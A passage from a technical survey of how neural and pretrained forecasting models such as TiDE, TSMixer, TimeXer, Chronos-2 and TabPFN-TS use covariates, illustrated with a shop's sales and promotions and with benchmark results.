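PatchTST is a Transformer, a network built on attention, that reads only the past of the target. Das and colleagues attribute its poor score to the lack of covariates, but that cannot be the whole explanation. Exponential smoothing, the competition's best benchmark, also uses no covariates, yet it scored 0.671, ahead of both PatchTST and DeepAR, though behind the winning entry's 0.520. The gap between PatchTST's 0.976 and TiDE's 0.611 therefore reflects how well each network suited these data, with their many days of zero sales, more than the value of covariates.

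The two TiDE rows are a fairer comparison. Events, food-benefit days and identities together cut the error by about 4%, which is more than the variation between training runs. Das and colleagues do not list prices among the features, so the experiment leaves out the covariate a retailer controls most directly.

### TSMixer keeps the window as a grid

*TSMixer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) keeps the inputs in a grid, with one row per time step and one column per variable, instead of one long list. Its layers alternate between mixing values along time, with the same weights for every column, and mixing values across variables, with the same weights for every row. With L time steps and C variables, the number of weights grows with L + C instead of L × C.

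To use all three types of covariate, the extended version first converts the past inputs into a grid with H rows. It adds the known-future covariates, which already have H rows, as extra columns and repeats the static values in every row. Each row then holds everything the model has for one future day.

On the M5 data, TSMixer scored 0.737 with past inputs only, 0.697 with known-future covariates added, 0.657 with static covariates added and 0.640 with both (lower is better). TFT scored 0.670. The static covariates (series identities) helped more than the known-future ones (the calendar of events), though scores varied a good deal between training runs. The TSMixer paper's DeepAR and PatchTST scores are identical to those in the TiDE paper, including the margins of error, so the two papers are not independent evidence about those models.

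### Speed, size and errors that don't build up

A fixed-window model is fast because the network runs once per forecast. DeepAR needs 200 paths of 24 steps each to forecast a day of hourly prices, while N-BEATSx produces all 24 prices in about 5 milliseconds. Olivares and colleagues retrained N-BEATSx every day as new prices arrived, and each retraining took about 75 seconds on one graphics card. The plain feed-forward network took 51 seconds, and LEAR took 19 seconds on an ordinary processor.

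TiDE's computing time grows in proportion to the length of the history, while PatchTST's grows with the square of that length because attention compares every block of the history with every other. When Das and colleagues timed both on hourly electricity data, TiDE produced forecasts about ten times faster, and PatchTST ran out of memory once the history reached 1,440 hours. This speed advantage depends on long histories. In Chen and colleagues' M5 experiment, which used only 35 days of history, PatchTST trained in about 15 minutes, while the extended TSMixer took more than three hours.

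These models can also be small. The extended TSMixer had 244,000 parameters on M5, compared with 1 million for DeepAR and 2.9 million for TFT.

Because these models forecast directly, errors do not build up within the horizon. Nixtla says recursive models can still take less compute, which is plausible for short horizons, where a small network runs only a few times. Like MQ-RNN, the direct models produce no sample paths, so the shop cannot get the range of a three-day total from them.

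### Why L and H are fixed

A feed-forward layer is a table of weights with one column per input and one row per output. If the shop's model reads 14 days instead of 7, its input grows from 17 numbers to 31, and the trained table has no columns for the additional numbers. If the shop wants five days of forecasts instead of three, the table lacks two rows. Either change requires training a new model.

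The Darts code for TiDE calculates the encoder's size from the four terms of the formula above, using the compressed covariates instead of the raw ones. In the original model, all time-varying covariates are known in advance. Darts adds a separate projection for past-only covariates. The user chooses L and H when creating the model, before it has read any data.

Choosing L means deciding how much of the past still matters. Das and colleagues prove a result for linear systems in which covariates feed a hidden state, and the state keeps at most a fraction γ < 1 of itself from one step to the next. A covariate's influence after k steps therefore shrinks at least as fast as γ^k. This means a linear model that reads a short window can come within any error ε of the best predictor of this kind, and the window length it needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. In the shop, where half of each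 deviation carries over to the next day, a seven-day window misses less than 1% of any deviation that arose before the window began.

The proof does not cover effects that return after a long gap, such as Christmas. A model with a short window still needs calendar covariates for these effects.

### Short histories and padding

A new shop may have less history than the window requires. According to Darts' *Torch Forecasting Models*, a guide to the library's neural networks, a series needs at least L steps for a forecast and L + H steps for training. A model with a seven-day window cannot make forecasts for a shop that opened five days ago, and one with a 365-day window excludes every shop in its first year.

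The alternative is padding, which fills the missing days with made-up values. Nixtla's documentation for its version of NBEATSx describes an optional setting that puts zeros at the start of short series. By default, the software accepts training windows with a single real data point, but users can require a larger share of real data.

Padding with zeros can harm forecasts because a zero also means that the shop sold nothing. If a shop has been open for two days and sold 100 and 112 units, its padded window is 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 100, 112. The linear layer in the shop example would still forecast 106, since its only nonzero weight on sales is for today. A network that had learned to rely on the average of the past week would start from about 30 units, although the shop averaged 106 on the days it was open. The modeller can add a covariate that equals 1 on real days and 0 on padded ones, and include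 padded windows in the training data so that the network learns what this covariate means.

### Forecasting beyond the horizon

A model trained to predict three days can still forecast ten by continuing block by block, but the covariates must then extend further. For a forecast of n steps, Darts requires the following.

| Length of forecast | Past-only covariates up to | Known-future covariates up to |
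|---|---|---|
| n ≤ H | T | T + H |
| n > H | T + n − H | T + n |

To forecast ten days with its three-day model, the shop would need the promotion plan for all ten days and footfall figures for the first seven, which it doesn't have.

Even if the shop wants only tomorrow's sales, it has to supply the promotion plan up to T+3, because the network's input list has places for all three future flags. A model that forecasts 28 days would need 28 days of promotion plans even for a one-day forecast.

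The Darts guide illustrates the same problem with an ice-cream shop whose model reads seven days of sales and measured temperatures and predicts one day of sales. A three-day forecast requires temperatures for two more days, so the guide appends a weather forecast to the measurements, although the model has learned only from measured temperatures. Training with H = 3 from the start would avoid the need for extra temperatures, but it requires a larger network and a separate set of outputs to learn for each additional day.

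### Too many covariates, in a fixed order

A covariate's position in the input decides which weights apply to it. If a data pipeline swaps the price and temperature columns, the network still produces a forecast, but a meaningless one. Adding a covariate means retraining, as with DeepAR and TFT.

Flattening also has no built-in way to ignore a useless covariate. All the covariate's values enter the first layer, and training has to push their weights towards zero. In *Aura*, Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2026) criticise TiDE and N-BEATSx for this, arguing that models which simply join the target and covariates often fail to separate useful signals from noise. Hu and Ai likewise count N-BEATSx among the models with no protection against corrupted covariates.

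Both models have general defences against overfitting. Olivares and colleagues tuned a penalty on large coefficients and a dropout rate. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training so that it cannot depend too much on any one of them. For TiDE on the electricity data, they selected a dropout rate of one half, the highest they tried. These methods restrain all the weights, including those on useful covariates, without removing any inputs.

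## How do attention-based and pretrained models read new covariates?

TFT, N-BEATSx and TiDE must be retrained before they can use a covariate that was missing from their training data. Attention can avoid this because an attention layer applies the same weights to every token, however many there are. If each covariate enters as its own tokens, a new covariate adds tokens without changing the weights. A forecaster can then be trained once, on many series, and later accept a promotion plan or a temperature forecast from a dataset that wasn't in its training data.

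The difficult part is turning a covariate into tokens that keep the right information.

### A promotion inside a patch

Most current forecasters cut a series into patches of P consecutive steps and treat each patch as one token, because the computation in attention grows with the square of the number of tokens. A history of L steps becomes L/P tokens, rounded up (Ortigossa, Lutsker and Segal, 2026, *MoHETS*). Chronos-2 uses patches of 16 steps, so its longest history of 8,192 steps becomes 512 tokens. Attention then compares about 262,000 pairs of tokens, instead of the 67 million it would compare if each step were a token.

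Patches suit a series such as sales, where neighbouring days resemble each other and a block's level and shape contain most of the useful information. They suit a promotion flag badly. In daily data, a 16-day patch with one promotion holds fifteen zeros and a single 1, and the useful information is the position of that 1. Attention gives each token one weight, so a sales token can put a high weight on the block that contains the promotion but can't single out the day. The token's vector has to preserve the day's position, and later layers have to use it to raise the forecast for the right day. The vector is large enough for this, since the smaller t0 model converts each patch of 32 steps into 512 numbers. But the network has to learn the alignment, whereas a regression has it built in.

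Sixteen-day patches also don't line up with calendar weeks. If one patch starts on a Monday, the next starts on a Wednesday. To keep the model from relying on particular patch boundaries, Meyer and colleagues shift the edges of each training series by a random amount of up to one patch.

### TimeXer gives each covariate one token

TimeXer (2024) splits only the target into patches and represents each covariate's whole series as a single token. A learned "global" token gathers information about the target as a whole. According to *Expert System for Bitcoin Forecasting* (2025), the target's tokens first exchange information through self-attention, and the global token then takes in information from the covariates through cross-attention.

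Let g be the global token and cⱼ the token of covariate j. Leaving out refinements, the cross-attention step computes

wⱼ = softmax( (W_q g) · (W_k cⱼ) / √d )

g_new = g + Σⱼ wⱼ · W_v cⱼ

where d is the length of the vectors being compared. W_q turns the global token into a query, W_k turns each covariate token into a key, and the softmax converts the matches between them into weights. W_v produces the information that the global token collects. In the next layer, the target's patches obtain that information from the global token.

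TimeXer's attention formula has no matrix whose size depends on the number of covariates. Covariates also don't need to line up with the target in time, because attention never matches a particular day of one with a particular day of the other. For this reason, Ortigossa and colleagues credit TimeXer with easing problems of misaligned and partly observed covariates.

Representing a covariate as one vector can lose information about timing. For the shop, that vector has to hold the complete promotion record, including the day a promotion falls on. This works reasonably well for a slow covariate such as an economic index, but poorly for a flag that switches on for a day. MoHETS keeps the timing by cutting the covariates into patches too, with the target's patches as queries and the covariate patches as keys and values. However, it first merges all covariates through a linear layer, so the number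 of covariates is fixed again.

When a model has only one covariate, that covariate always gets a weight of 1, as with TFT's selection weights, so only the learned matrices can reduce its influence. This applies to *Expert System for Bitcoin Forecasting*, which gave TimeXer one covariate, global liquidity, roughly the amount of money circulating in the world's financial system. *A Comprehensive Survey of Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) warns that users have to pick TimeXer's covariates themselves and that unsuitable ones can make its forecasts worse. *Temporal Window Smoothing of Exogenous Variables for Improved Time Series Prediction* (2025) criticizes TiDE, N-BEATSx and TimeXer for taking covariates in raw form. Its method first cleans each covariate using patterns found across the whole training set.

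TimeXer still needs training on each new dataset. Its contribution is to represent covariates as a set of tokens that the target attends to.

### What goes into Chronos-2

Chronos-2, a 120-million-parameter model from Amazon, needs no training on the user's data. It arranges the target and the covariates as rows of a grid, with one column per time step, including the steps in the forecast period. It then prepares every row in the same way.

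First comes scaling. For each row, the model takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the historical values and computes

scaled value = arcsinh( (value − μ) / σ )

The arcsinh function hardly changes small numbers and compresses large ones, so 0.5 becomes 0.48. Large values occur with rare events. If a shop runs promotions on one day in a hundred, the standardized promotion flag is about 10 on those days, and arcsinh reduces it to about 3.

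The example shop's sales average 104 with a standard deviation of 15.6, so today's sales of 112 become 0.49. The shop runs promotions on one day in ten, so the promotion flag has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. A 1 becomes 1.82 and a 0 becomes −0.33. Suppose the shop also records footfall, which averages 300 visitors with a standard deviation of 40, and had 320 visitors today.

Next, the model fills unknown future values with zeros and adds a mask, a second row that holds 1 where a value is real and 0 where it is missing.

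| Row | Today | T+1 | T+2 | T+3 | Mask for T+1 to T+3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Footfall | 0.48 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Promotion | −0.33 | −0.33 | 1.82 | −0.33 | 1, 1, 1 |

After scaling, an average day has the value zero, so only the mask distinguishes it from a missing day. The same mask marks gaps in the history.

The mask is also the only thing that separates types of covariate. Sales and footfall look the same to the model because both are known only up to today. Chronos-2 therefore treats a past-only covariate like a second target. It forecasts footfall along with sales, and the user ignores the footfall forecast. This resembles joint prediction in a recurrent network, but Chronos-2 does not feed the predicted footfall back in as an input for the next day, so its errors cannot accumulate that way.

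This scheme can't use static covariates. If the shop entered its floor area as a constant row, subtracting the mean would turn the row to zeros, whatever the area. Ansari and colleagues list static properties as future work, and Meyer and colleagues also leave them out of t0.

The model then cuts each row into patches. It cuts the history and the future separately, so no patch contains both past and future steps. A year of daily sales gives 23 patches, with three days of padding at the start. The shop's three-day horizon gives one patch with three real positions and 13 padded ones. For each patch, a small network takes 48 numbers (16 scaled values, 16 mask values and 16 numbers that give each step's position in time) and produces one token. The same network handles sales, footfall and promotions.

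### Attention along time, then across the group

Chronos-2 alternates two kinds of attention layer. Time attention works within a row, so each sales token collects information from the other sales tokens, and each promotion token from the other promotion tokens. Group attention works within a column, so the sales token for a given 16 days collects information from the footfall and promotion tokens for the same 16 days. The user gives each row a group number, and rows exchange information only if their numbers match.

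The model's design would allow it to forecast sales for the promotion day, T+2, as follows. Group attention lets each past sales token draw on the promotion token for the same days, so it can encode that sales ran about 40 units higher on promotion days. Time attention passes this information to the future sales token. A second round of group attention gives that token the promotion plan, which has a promotion in second position, and the final layers raise the forecast for the second day. Ansari and colleagues leave extracting such mechanisms from the trained model to future work.

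Chronos-2 estimates a promotion's effect from the history each time it makes a forecast, without changing its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. A regression would instead store the effect as a coefficient. Because Chronos-2 estimates the effect anew each time, the same model can handle a shop where promotions add 40 units and one where they add 5, but the history has to contain promotions.

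The final layers turn each future sales token into 21 quantiles (0.01 to 0.99) for each of its 16 steps, then undo the scaling. A scaled median of 1.65 for T+2 becomes 104 + 15.6 × sinh(1.65), or about 143 units. The model forecasts up to 1,024 steps in one pass. Like MQ-RNN, it produces no sample paths.

Chronos-2 forecasts longer horizons block by block, as Meyer and colleagues describe. It copies the history once per quantile level, extends each copy with that level's forecast, and pools the results. This procedure carries the uncertainty of one block into the next.

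Group numbers also let a model forecast several series together, even without covariates. If all the shops in a chain get the same number, the forecast for a shop with a short history can use the other shops' data.

### Why new covariates need no new weights, and what they cost

Unlike in TFT's selection network, no matrix in Chronos-2 has a size that depends on the number of variables, so a fourth row passes through the same patch network and attention matrices as the first three. Row order doesn't matter either, because group attention has no position codes. Swapping the price and temperature rows doesn't change the sales forecast, whereas the same swap would make a flattened network's forecast unreliable.

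Each added covariate series takes up memory. The simplest way to give a Transformer several series is to join their tokens into one sequence, as the earlier pretrained model Moirai-1 does. With V series of N tokens each, attention then scores (V·N)² pairs. If attention instead runs separately along time and across the group of series, it scores V·N² pairs along time and N·V² across the group.

| Series | Pairs in one long sequence | Pairs along time | Pairs across the group |
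|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26.2 million | 2.6 million | 0.05 million |
| 20 | 104.9 million | 5.2 million | 0.2 million |

The table assumes a full history of 512 tokens per series. Doubling the number of series, V, quadruples the work for the long sequence and slightly more than doubles it for the split version. Ansari and colleagues accordingly describe Chronos-2's memory as growing with V and Moirai-1's as growing with V². Strictly, the group part still contains a V² term, but it stays small as long as there are far fewer series than tokens per series. It is negligible for a shop with 20 covariates but would be the larger part for a chain that puts a thousand stores into one group.

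### The two-hop leak

A model that alternates attention along time and across variables can leak future sales into its own training, as the t0 report shows. Like Chronos-2, t0 alternates the two, with two layers along time for every one across variables, but it trains on more forecasts per series. Chronos-2 splits each training series once, into a history and a future, and hides the future sales. t0 makes a forecast at every patch boundary, up to 255 of them in a series of 8,192 steps, much as MQ-RNN does with forking-sequences. The sales that one forecast has to predict are therefore inputs for the next, and the model must keep them from reaching the earlier forecast.

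In the sales and footfall rows, t0 lets each token attend only to earlier tokens in its row. Future promotions are known, so tokens in the promotion row can attend to both earlier and later ones, which gives this month's token access to next month's plan. This also makes it possible for future sales to leak. With daily data, a 32-step patch covers about a month, and when the model is learning to forecast February's sales from January's, the training series also contains February's sales.

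1. In an attention layer across variables, the promotion token for February absorbs February's sales.
2. In a layer along time, the promotion token for January looks ahead and absorbs the February token.
3. In the next layer across variables, the sales token for January absorbs the January promotion token, and February's sales with it.

The trained model would learn to copy the answer from the promotion row, even though each step looks harmless and no sales token ever attends to a later sales token. It would then fail in use, where February's sales don't exist yet. Meyer and colleagues prevent this leak by blocking the first step. Sales and footfall tokens may attend to the promotion tokens, but promotion tokens may not attend to them. The sales forecast can still use the promotion plan.

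Chronos-2 can let information flow both ways because the hidden sales never enter the network. t0's rule probably has a small drawback, since the promotion row cannot build up a record of how past promotions affected sales and the sales row has to do that alone.

Scaling could also leak future information. If t0 scaled January's sales by the mean of the whole year, the scaled values would show whether sales later rose. t0 therefore scales each value of the target and the past-only covariates using the mean and standard deviation up to that step. It scales known-future covariates using their full span, including the forecast period, which leaks nothing because their future values are already known.

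### Training on invented covariates

Pretrained models must learn from their training data how to use covariates in context, and real data offer few examples. In the collection of real series that Meyer and colleagues used, past-only covariates make up about a sixth of the values, and there are no known-future covariates. Ansari and colleagues used only synthetic data for all tasks with covariates. They remark that for a general-purpose model, the training data often matter more than the architecture.

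Their generator first draws simple series, such as random trends with seasonal cycles or random autoregressive processes, and then links several together. Some links act within the same time step, through a random matrix or a small random neural network that mixes the series. To create delayed links, the generator picks some series as outside influences, randomly links them to later values of other series, and simulates the result. Random recurrent networks produce more complicated delays. Finally, the generator labels some of the series as known-future covariates. The collection contains about 12 million of these linked series, each with 2 to 32 variables, and supplies half of the training tasks.

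In the shop example, this amounts to training on a vast number of imaginary shops. Promotions add 40 units immediately in one shop, add 15 units two days late in another, and have no effect in a third. Memorising any one of these effects doesn't help with the next shop, where the effect is different. Training therefore rewards a procedure for inferring the effect from each shop's history.

Meyer and colleagues also built a smaller set of 100,000 series by hand, with known effects. It includes closures, spikes, covariates that act before or after their date, covariates that modify each other, and decoys that carry no signal. The decoys are meant to teach the model to ignore useless covariates, which flattened networks struggle to do. Training starts with 10% of series from the multivariate sets and raises the share to 40%, on the assumption that using covariates is the harder skill.

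Yamaguchi, Suemitsu and colleagues (2026), in *CITRAS-FM*, took a third approach, CovSynth, which makes covariates out of real targets. It splits a target into trend, seasonal pattern and remainder. The target's own history explains the remainder least, so that is the part a useful covariate ought to help predict. CovSynth imitates events by marking the steps where the remainder passes a threshold, which yields a flag like one for promotions. It imitates slow or periodic influences by blending the remainder with the trend or the seasonal pattern. It adds random noise and uses random blending weights to keep the covariate from matching the target too closely.

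This gives covariates a realistic shape, but it makes them informative by construction. A known-future covariate derived this way contains information about the values being forecast, like the artificial covariates that Davies gave to the LSTMs. A model trained only on such covariates would have little opportunity to learn to ignore uninformative ones. Yamaguchi and colleagues reduce the problem by drawing a third of the training series from a causal generator, with randomly assigned roles, and another third from series without covariates.

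### Four relatives

Several other pretrained models accept covariates, and most follow the same plan with a change in one place.

TimesFM-3, which Google released on 31 August 2026, has about 330 million parameters and alternates attention along time and across variables. Its input patches are 32 steps long and its output patches 64, according to *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026). Because successive output patches overlap, the model blends them. It also removes strong trends before processing a series. Its weights are licensed for non-commercial use only, so the shop can't use it.

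*TiRex-2* (2026) replaces attention along time with xLSTM blocks, a modern form of the recurrent network behind DeepAR, and keeps attention across variables. It comes in two versions, one for fev-bench and one for GIFT-Eval, with the same architecture but different training data. For example, only the fev-bench version was trained on records of Microsoft's and Google's data centres.

TS-ICL does not use patches. Meyer and colleagues describe it as a regression aligned by timestamp, so a series is never cut at arbitrary boundaries and a one-day promotion stays matched to its date.

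CITRAS-FM is much smaller, with 7 million parameters, and aligns covariates with the forecast differently. A sales token for one patch is used to predict the next patch, but attention across variables normally gives it access only to the promotion token for its own patch. CITRAS-FM shifts the known-future rows one patch to the left, so the sales token can attend to the promotion plan for the period being predicted. Along the time axis, each token can attend only to its own and earlier patches, even in the promotion row. With daily data and patches of 24 steps, a forecast for the first 24 days therefore cannot respond to a holiday on day 30. A similar restriction hurt TFT's forecasts before Christmas. t0 avoids it because its promotion tokens attend to both earlier and later patches.

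CITRAS-FM's small size makes it fast. On a desktop processor without a graphics card, Yamaguchi and colleagues forecast four business measures of an online shop from 35 covariates. CITRAS-FM took 0.05 seconds per forecast, and Chronos-2 took 1.8 seconds.

### Each time step as a row in a table

TabPFN-TS needs no time-series model at all. Hoo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *From Tables to Time*, took TabPFN-v2, a Transformer of 11 million parameters trained on millions of synthetic tables, and gave it a forecasting problem written as a table. TabPFN-v2 takes rows with known answers and predicts the answers for new rows, without any fitting. If today is a Monday, the shop's table might end like this:

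| Day | Running index | Weekday (sine, cosine) | Promotion | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 364 | 0, 1 | 0 | 112 |
| T+1 | 365 | 0.78, 0.62 | 0 | ? |
| T+2 | 366 | 0.97, −0.22 | 1 | ? |
| T+3 | 367 | 0.43, −0.90 | 0 | ? |

The real table has more columns, with a sine and a cosine for each of eight calendar cycles, from the second of the minute to the month of the year, and one column for the year itself. A frequency analysis of the history adds cycles that the calendar doesn't cover, such as tides.

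This approach can handle a one-day promotion because each day has its own row. The table can mix categories and numbers, and adding a covariate only requires a new column. But each column needs a value in the future rows, so footfall can't be included. Hoo and colleagues also leave out lagged sales, because the rows for T+2 and T+3 would then depend on earlier predictions. Half of today's deviation carries over to tomorrow, and the model can capture this only through the running index, which identifies today's row as the closest in time. The table also doesn't show whether yesterday was a promotion day, though the shop could add that column because the plan is known.

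The design is slow because TabPFN-v2 processes each series as a separate table and compares every row with every other, without grouping rows into patches to reduce their number. Hoo and colleagues found that TabPFN-TS took about 30 times as long to run as two patch-based models, Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM-2.0. In Yamaguchi and colleagues' test, TabPFN-TS took 46.5 seconds and Chronos-2 took 1.8 seconds.

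### Adding covariates to a model that has none

Many strong pretrained models read only the target. Instead of replacing such a model, a team can keep its weights frozen and attach a small network, called an adapter, that brings in the covariates. *ChronosX* (2025) does this for pretrained models such as Chronos, with separate blocks for past-only and known-future covariates. *LightGTS-Cov* works at the very end, where its correction is easiest to follow. The frozen model produces its usual forecast, a small network computes a correction from the covariates, and the two are added:

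forecast = target-only forecast + correction from covariates

For the shop, the target-only forecast might be 106, 103 and 101.5, and the correction 0, 40 and 0. If the covariates are useless, training can push the correction towards zero and leave the original forecast intact. The add-on has about 100,000 parameters, compared with about a million in the original model.

*LightGTS-Cov* also lists other adapters, including CoRA, which uses each covariate's estimated relevance to guide what it injects, and UniCA, which first converts different kinds of covariate into a common form. All of these adapters need training data from the task at hand. The correction network in *LightGTS-Cov* joins the covariates into one list, so adding the loyalty scheme would require retraining it. Using an adapter therefore gives up the main advantage of a pretrained model, but lets the team keep a forecaster it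 already trusts.

COSMIC can use new covariates without retraining. Like Chronos-2, it is pretrained on series with synthetic covariates and infers a covariate's effect from the history. It forecasts one target at a time and does not accept categorical covariates, and its memory use grows with the square of the number of series.

The simplest add-on is a linear regression, which Google's software for the TimesFM models offers as an option. The software fits the regression to the history of the series being forecast, so a new covariate adds only one coefficient and requires no training. In one mode, the regression comes first and TimesFM forecasts what it leaves unexplained. For the shop, the regression estimates 100 + 40·z, which leaves a deviation of 12 today. TimesFM then forecasts the next three deviations, ideally as 6, 3 and 1.5, and adding the regression's estimates back gives 106,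 143 and 101.5. This method is regression with ARIMA errors, with a pretrained network in place of the ARIMA part.

In the other mode, TimesFM forecasts sales first and the regression then models its errors. The order matters after a promotion. If the shop had sold 152 units today with a promotion running, the regression-first mode would still give TimesFM a deviation of 12. The forecast-first mode would give TimesFM the jump to 152 without the promotion data, and the model might carry part of the jump into tomorrow's forecast, as ARMAX does. Both modes share a linear regression's difficulty with interactions and past-only covariates.

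### Categories and calendars

A weekday or a product category must be converted to numbers before any of these models can use it. Plain numbering, as in DeepAR, puts Sunday and Monday far apart even though they are adjacent days. One-hot encoding uses a 0-or-1 column for each category, so the weekday takes seven columns and the hour takes 24. Cyclic encoding places the hours on a circle and records the sine and cosine of each hour's angle.

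Models need both the sine and the cosine of the time of day. With the sine alone, a model cannot tell 3 a.m. from 9 a.m., because both have the value 0.71. Hoo and colleagues gave TabPFN-v2 only sin(t) and had it continue the waves sin(2t), sin(3t) and so on up to sin(24t). It reproduced the odd-numbered waves and failed on all the even-numbered ones. The times t and π − t have the same sine. Odd-numbered waves also take equal values at those two times, but even-numbered waves take opposite values, so the model sees opposite targets for the same input. Adding cos(t) solved the problem.

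Target encoding replaces a category with the average value of the target for that category in the history. If the shop sold an average of 90 units on Mondays, every Monday is encoded as 90, including future ones. Chronos-2 uses target encoding when it forecasts one series, and falls back to numbering the categories when it forecasts several. The choice hardly matters for a covariate with only two values, because a promotion flag encoded as 0 and 1 and one encoded as average sales of 100 and 140 become the same numbers once the model has scaled them.

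With more categories, the choice of encoding matters a great deal. Kreusel, Beichter and colleagues (2026), in *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*, gave four pretrained models the same calendar information in seven encodings. The models forecast the next 24 hours on nine hourly datasets from energy, transport, traffic and water supply. The table shows the average MASE on public holidays (lower is better). The last column uses a single covariate, the target's average for the same hour and weekday, with holidays counted as Sundays.

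| Model | No covariates | Numbered | One-hot | Cyclic | Target average, holiday as Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 2.23 | 1.56 | 2.02 | 1.63 | 1.25 |
| TabPFN-TS-3 | 2.82 | 1.30 | 1.37 | 1.23 | 1.16 |
| TiRex-2 | 2.16 | 2.08 | 2.26 | 2.22 | 1.23 |
| TimesFM-3 | 2.12 | 1.38 | 1.55 | 1.31 | 1.00 |

Target averages gave every model its best or nearly best holiday forecasts, even though they add no information beyond the history. They express the calendar on the target's scale, so the covariate for a future hour is already a rough forecast. The average alone, used as a forecast, scored 1.54 on holidays, better than any of the four models did without covariates.

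Counting holidays as Sundays also helps with the shortage of holiday examples. The models take about eleven months of hourly history as input, so when they forecast Christmas, the previous Christmas falls just outside that window. Kreusel and colleagues also tried averaging past holidays separately for each weekday, which leaves very few days in each average. That encoding did worse than the Sunday rule in all four models, and worse than one-hot columns in TabPFN-TS-3.

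On ordinary days the gap between a model's best and worst encoding was much smaller, between 5% and 10%, and calendar covariates sometimes increased the error. One-hot columns raised Chronos-2's error by about 4% compared with no covariates. Kreusel and colleagues suggest that the 32 extra rows dilute the signal from the target's own history, where the daily and weekly patterns are already visible. TiRex-2 had trouble with as few as two covariates. When they split the information into a weekday average and a holiday average, its holiday error rose from 1.26 to 2.10. In an example they plotted, the effects of the two covariates almost cancelled out.

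A user may pick an encoding without noticing. In fev-bench, some categories are stored as numbers and others as text, and the software connecting each model to the benchmark treats each column according to its storage type alone. Chronos-2 can therefore receive a weekday column as a sales average if Monday is saved as the text "Monday", but as a quantity if it is saved as 0.

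## Which design is more accurate when the rest is held equal?

Almost every design described so far comes from a paper in which it outperformed other models. Those results rarely show which way of taking in covariates works best, because a new model usually differs from the others in other ways too. It has a different backbone (the part of the network that models the target's own history), its inventors have often tuned it more carefully, and it may receive covariates that the others don't. For example, TiDE's lead over PatchTST on the Walmart data reflected both a different network and extra covariates.

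### The same models with and without a calendar

*Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (Moretti, Marisca and colleagues, 2026) traces many contradictory results to differences that researchers treat as implementation details, including which inputs each model receives. The original versions of PatchTST, DLinear (a linear model) and Crossformer (which uses attention both along time and between series) take no covariates, but iTransformer, which uses attention between series, takes them. Researchers often compare such models directly, and many copy the rivals' scores from earlier papers instead of rerunning the models.

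Moretti and colleagues gave calendar covariates to the three models that lacked them. They also removed the covariates from iTransformer and a plain Transformer they had built as a reference. Every model took 96 steps as input and predicted the next 96. The table shows the mean squared error without covariates and then with them, averaged over three training runs (lower is better).

| Model | Electricity | Weather | Traffic | Solar power |
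|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Transformer | 0.155 → 0.136 | 0.161 → 0.153 | 0.479 → 0.417 | 0.206 → 0.196 |
| PatchTST | 0.134 → 0.128 | 0.180 → 0.174 | 0.383 → 0.355 | 0.225 → 0.196 |
| Crossformer | 0.141 → 0.139 | 0.154 → 0.154 | 0.540 → 0.548 | 0.177 → 0.176 |
| iTransformer | 0.167 → 0.154 | 0.176 → 0.170 | 0.444 → 0.409 | 0.221 → 0.197 |
| DLinear | 0.195 → 0.193 | 0.196 → 0.199 | 0.648 → 0.609 | 0.285 → 0.246 |

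The calendar lowered the error in 17 of the 20 cases, by up to 14%. The short windows probably explain much of this. For hourly traffic, a 96-step window covers four days. A window from Monday to Thursday looks much like one from Tuesday to Friday, so a model without a calendar has little to distinguish a coming Friday from a coming Saturday. For solar power, recorded every ten minutes, 96 steps cover only 16 hours.

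One model can outrank another just because their inputs differ. On the solar data, PatchTST without covariates has an error of 0.225 and iTransformer with them has 0.197, so comparing the models with their original inputs would make iTransformer's design look 12% better. With the same covariates, PatchTST's error falls to 0.196, almost the same as iTransformer's.

Another hidden difference is whether some of a model's parameters are specific to each series. Such parameters work much like a static covariate that identifies the series. On the electricity dataset, they cut the error of TimeMixer, a network that processes the series at several resolutions, from 0.180 to 0.151, a larger improvement than calendar covariates gave any model there. On the traffic dataset, they made three of the four models worse and left TimeMixer unchanged.

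Moretti and colleagues then gave all the models the same covariates, tuned them the same way and, on most datasets, lengthened the window. A plain feed-forward network's error was within about 3% of PatchTST's on three datasets and 9% higher on traffic. The choice of backbone, the focus of most papers, mattered less than those papers suggest.

The on-off comparison measures the effect of having covariates, but it can't show which route for taking them in is more accurate, because each model used only one. Calendar variables are also an easy case, since a model with a longer history could infer much of the same information from the target.

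### Swapping only the part that takes in covariates

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct answer in *On the Divergence of Accuracy and Mechanism Consistency*. They kept the backbone fixed and changed only how covariates enter, and they repeated this with seven backbones, including TimeXer, TiDE and PatchTST, on eight datasets with five random seeds.

Four of the datasets come from engineered systems (a greenhouse, a university building, district heating and a wastewater plant) and four from medicine (anaesthesia, intensive care and two sets of glucose readings). The covariates are mostly things that people set, such as vent openings and drug doses, but the engineered datasets also include outside influences such as the weather. All these covariates count as known-future because the models received their recorded values for the forecast period.

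In most of the variants, the backbone reads only the target's history, and a small network called an adapter then corrects its forecast. Let u(k) be the backbone's forecast for future step k. The adapter reads the covariates for that step, the step's position and a short summary of the history. Three kinds of correction are

residual: ŷ(k) = u(k) + c(k)

scale and shift: ŷ(k) = (1 + γ(k))·u(k) + β(k)

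gate: ŷ(k) = u(k) + α(k)·σ(b(k))

where the adapter computes c, γ, β, α and b, and σ works as a gate, as in TFT. In the shop example, a backbone that reads only sales would forecast 103 for the promotion day. A residual adapter could add 40. A scale-and-shift adapter could multiply by 1.2 and add 19.4. A gated adapter could propose a correction of 50 and let through 80% of it. All three arrive at 143.

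In the experiment, the corrections act on 32 numbers per time step instead of on the forecast value. A separate network, an autoencoder, learns beforehand to convert target values into these numbers and back. Predicting these numbers had lowered the error by 9.9% on average compared with predicting the values directly, so Zhang and colleagues used them throughout the comparison.

The table shows each of the seven methods' average rank, from 1 (best) to 7, over the 56 pairs of backbone and dataset. The third column compares each method's mean absolute error with that of concatenation.

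| How covariates enter | Average rank | Error relative to concatenation | Weights in the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 2.52 | −12.7% | 47,000 |
| Scale and shift | 2.91 | −12.6% | 43,000 |
| Residual | 3.43 | −11.7% | 38,000 |
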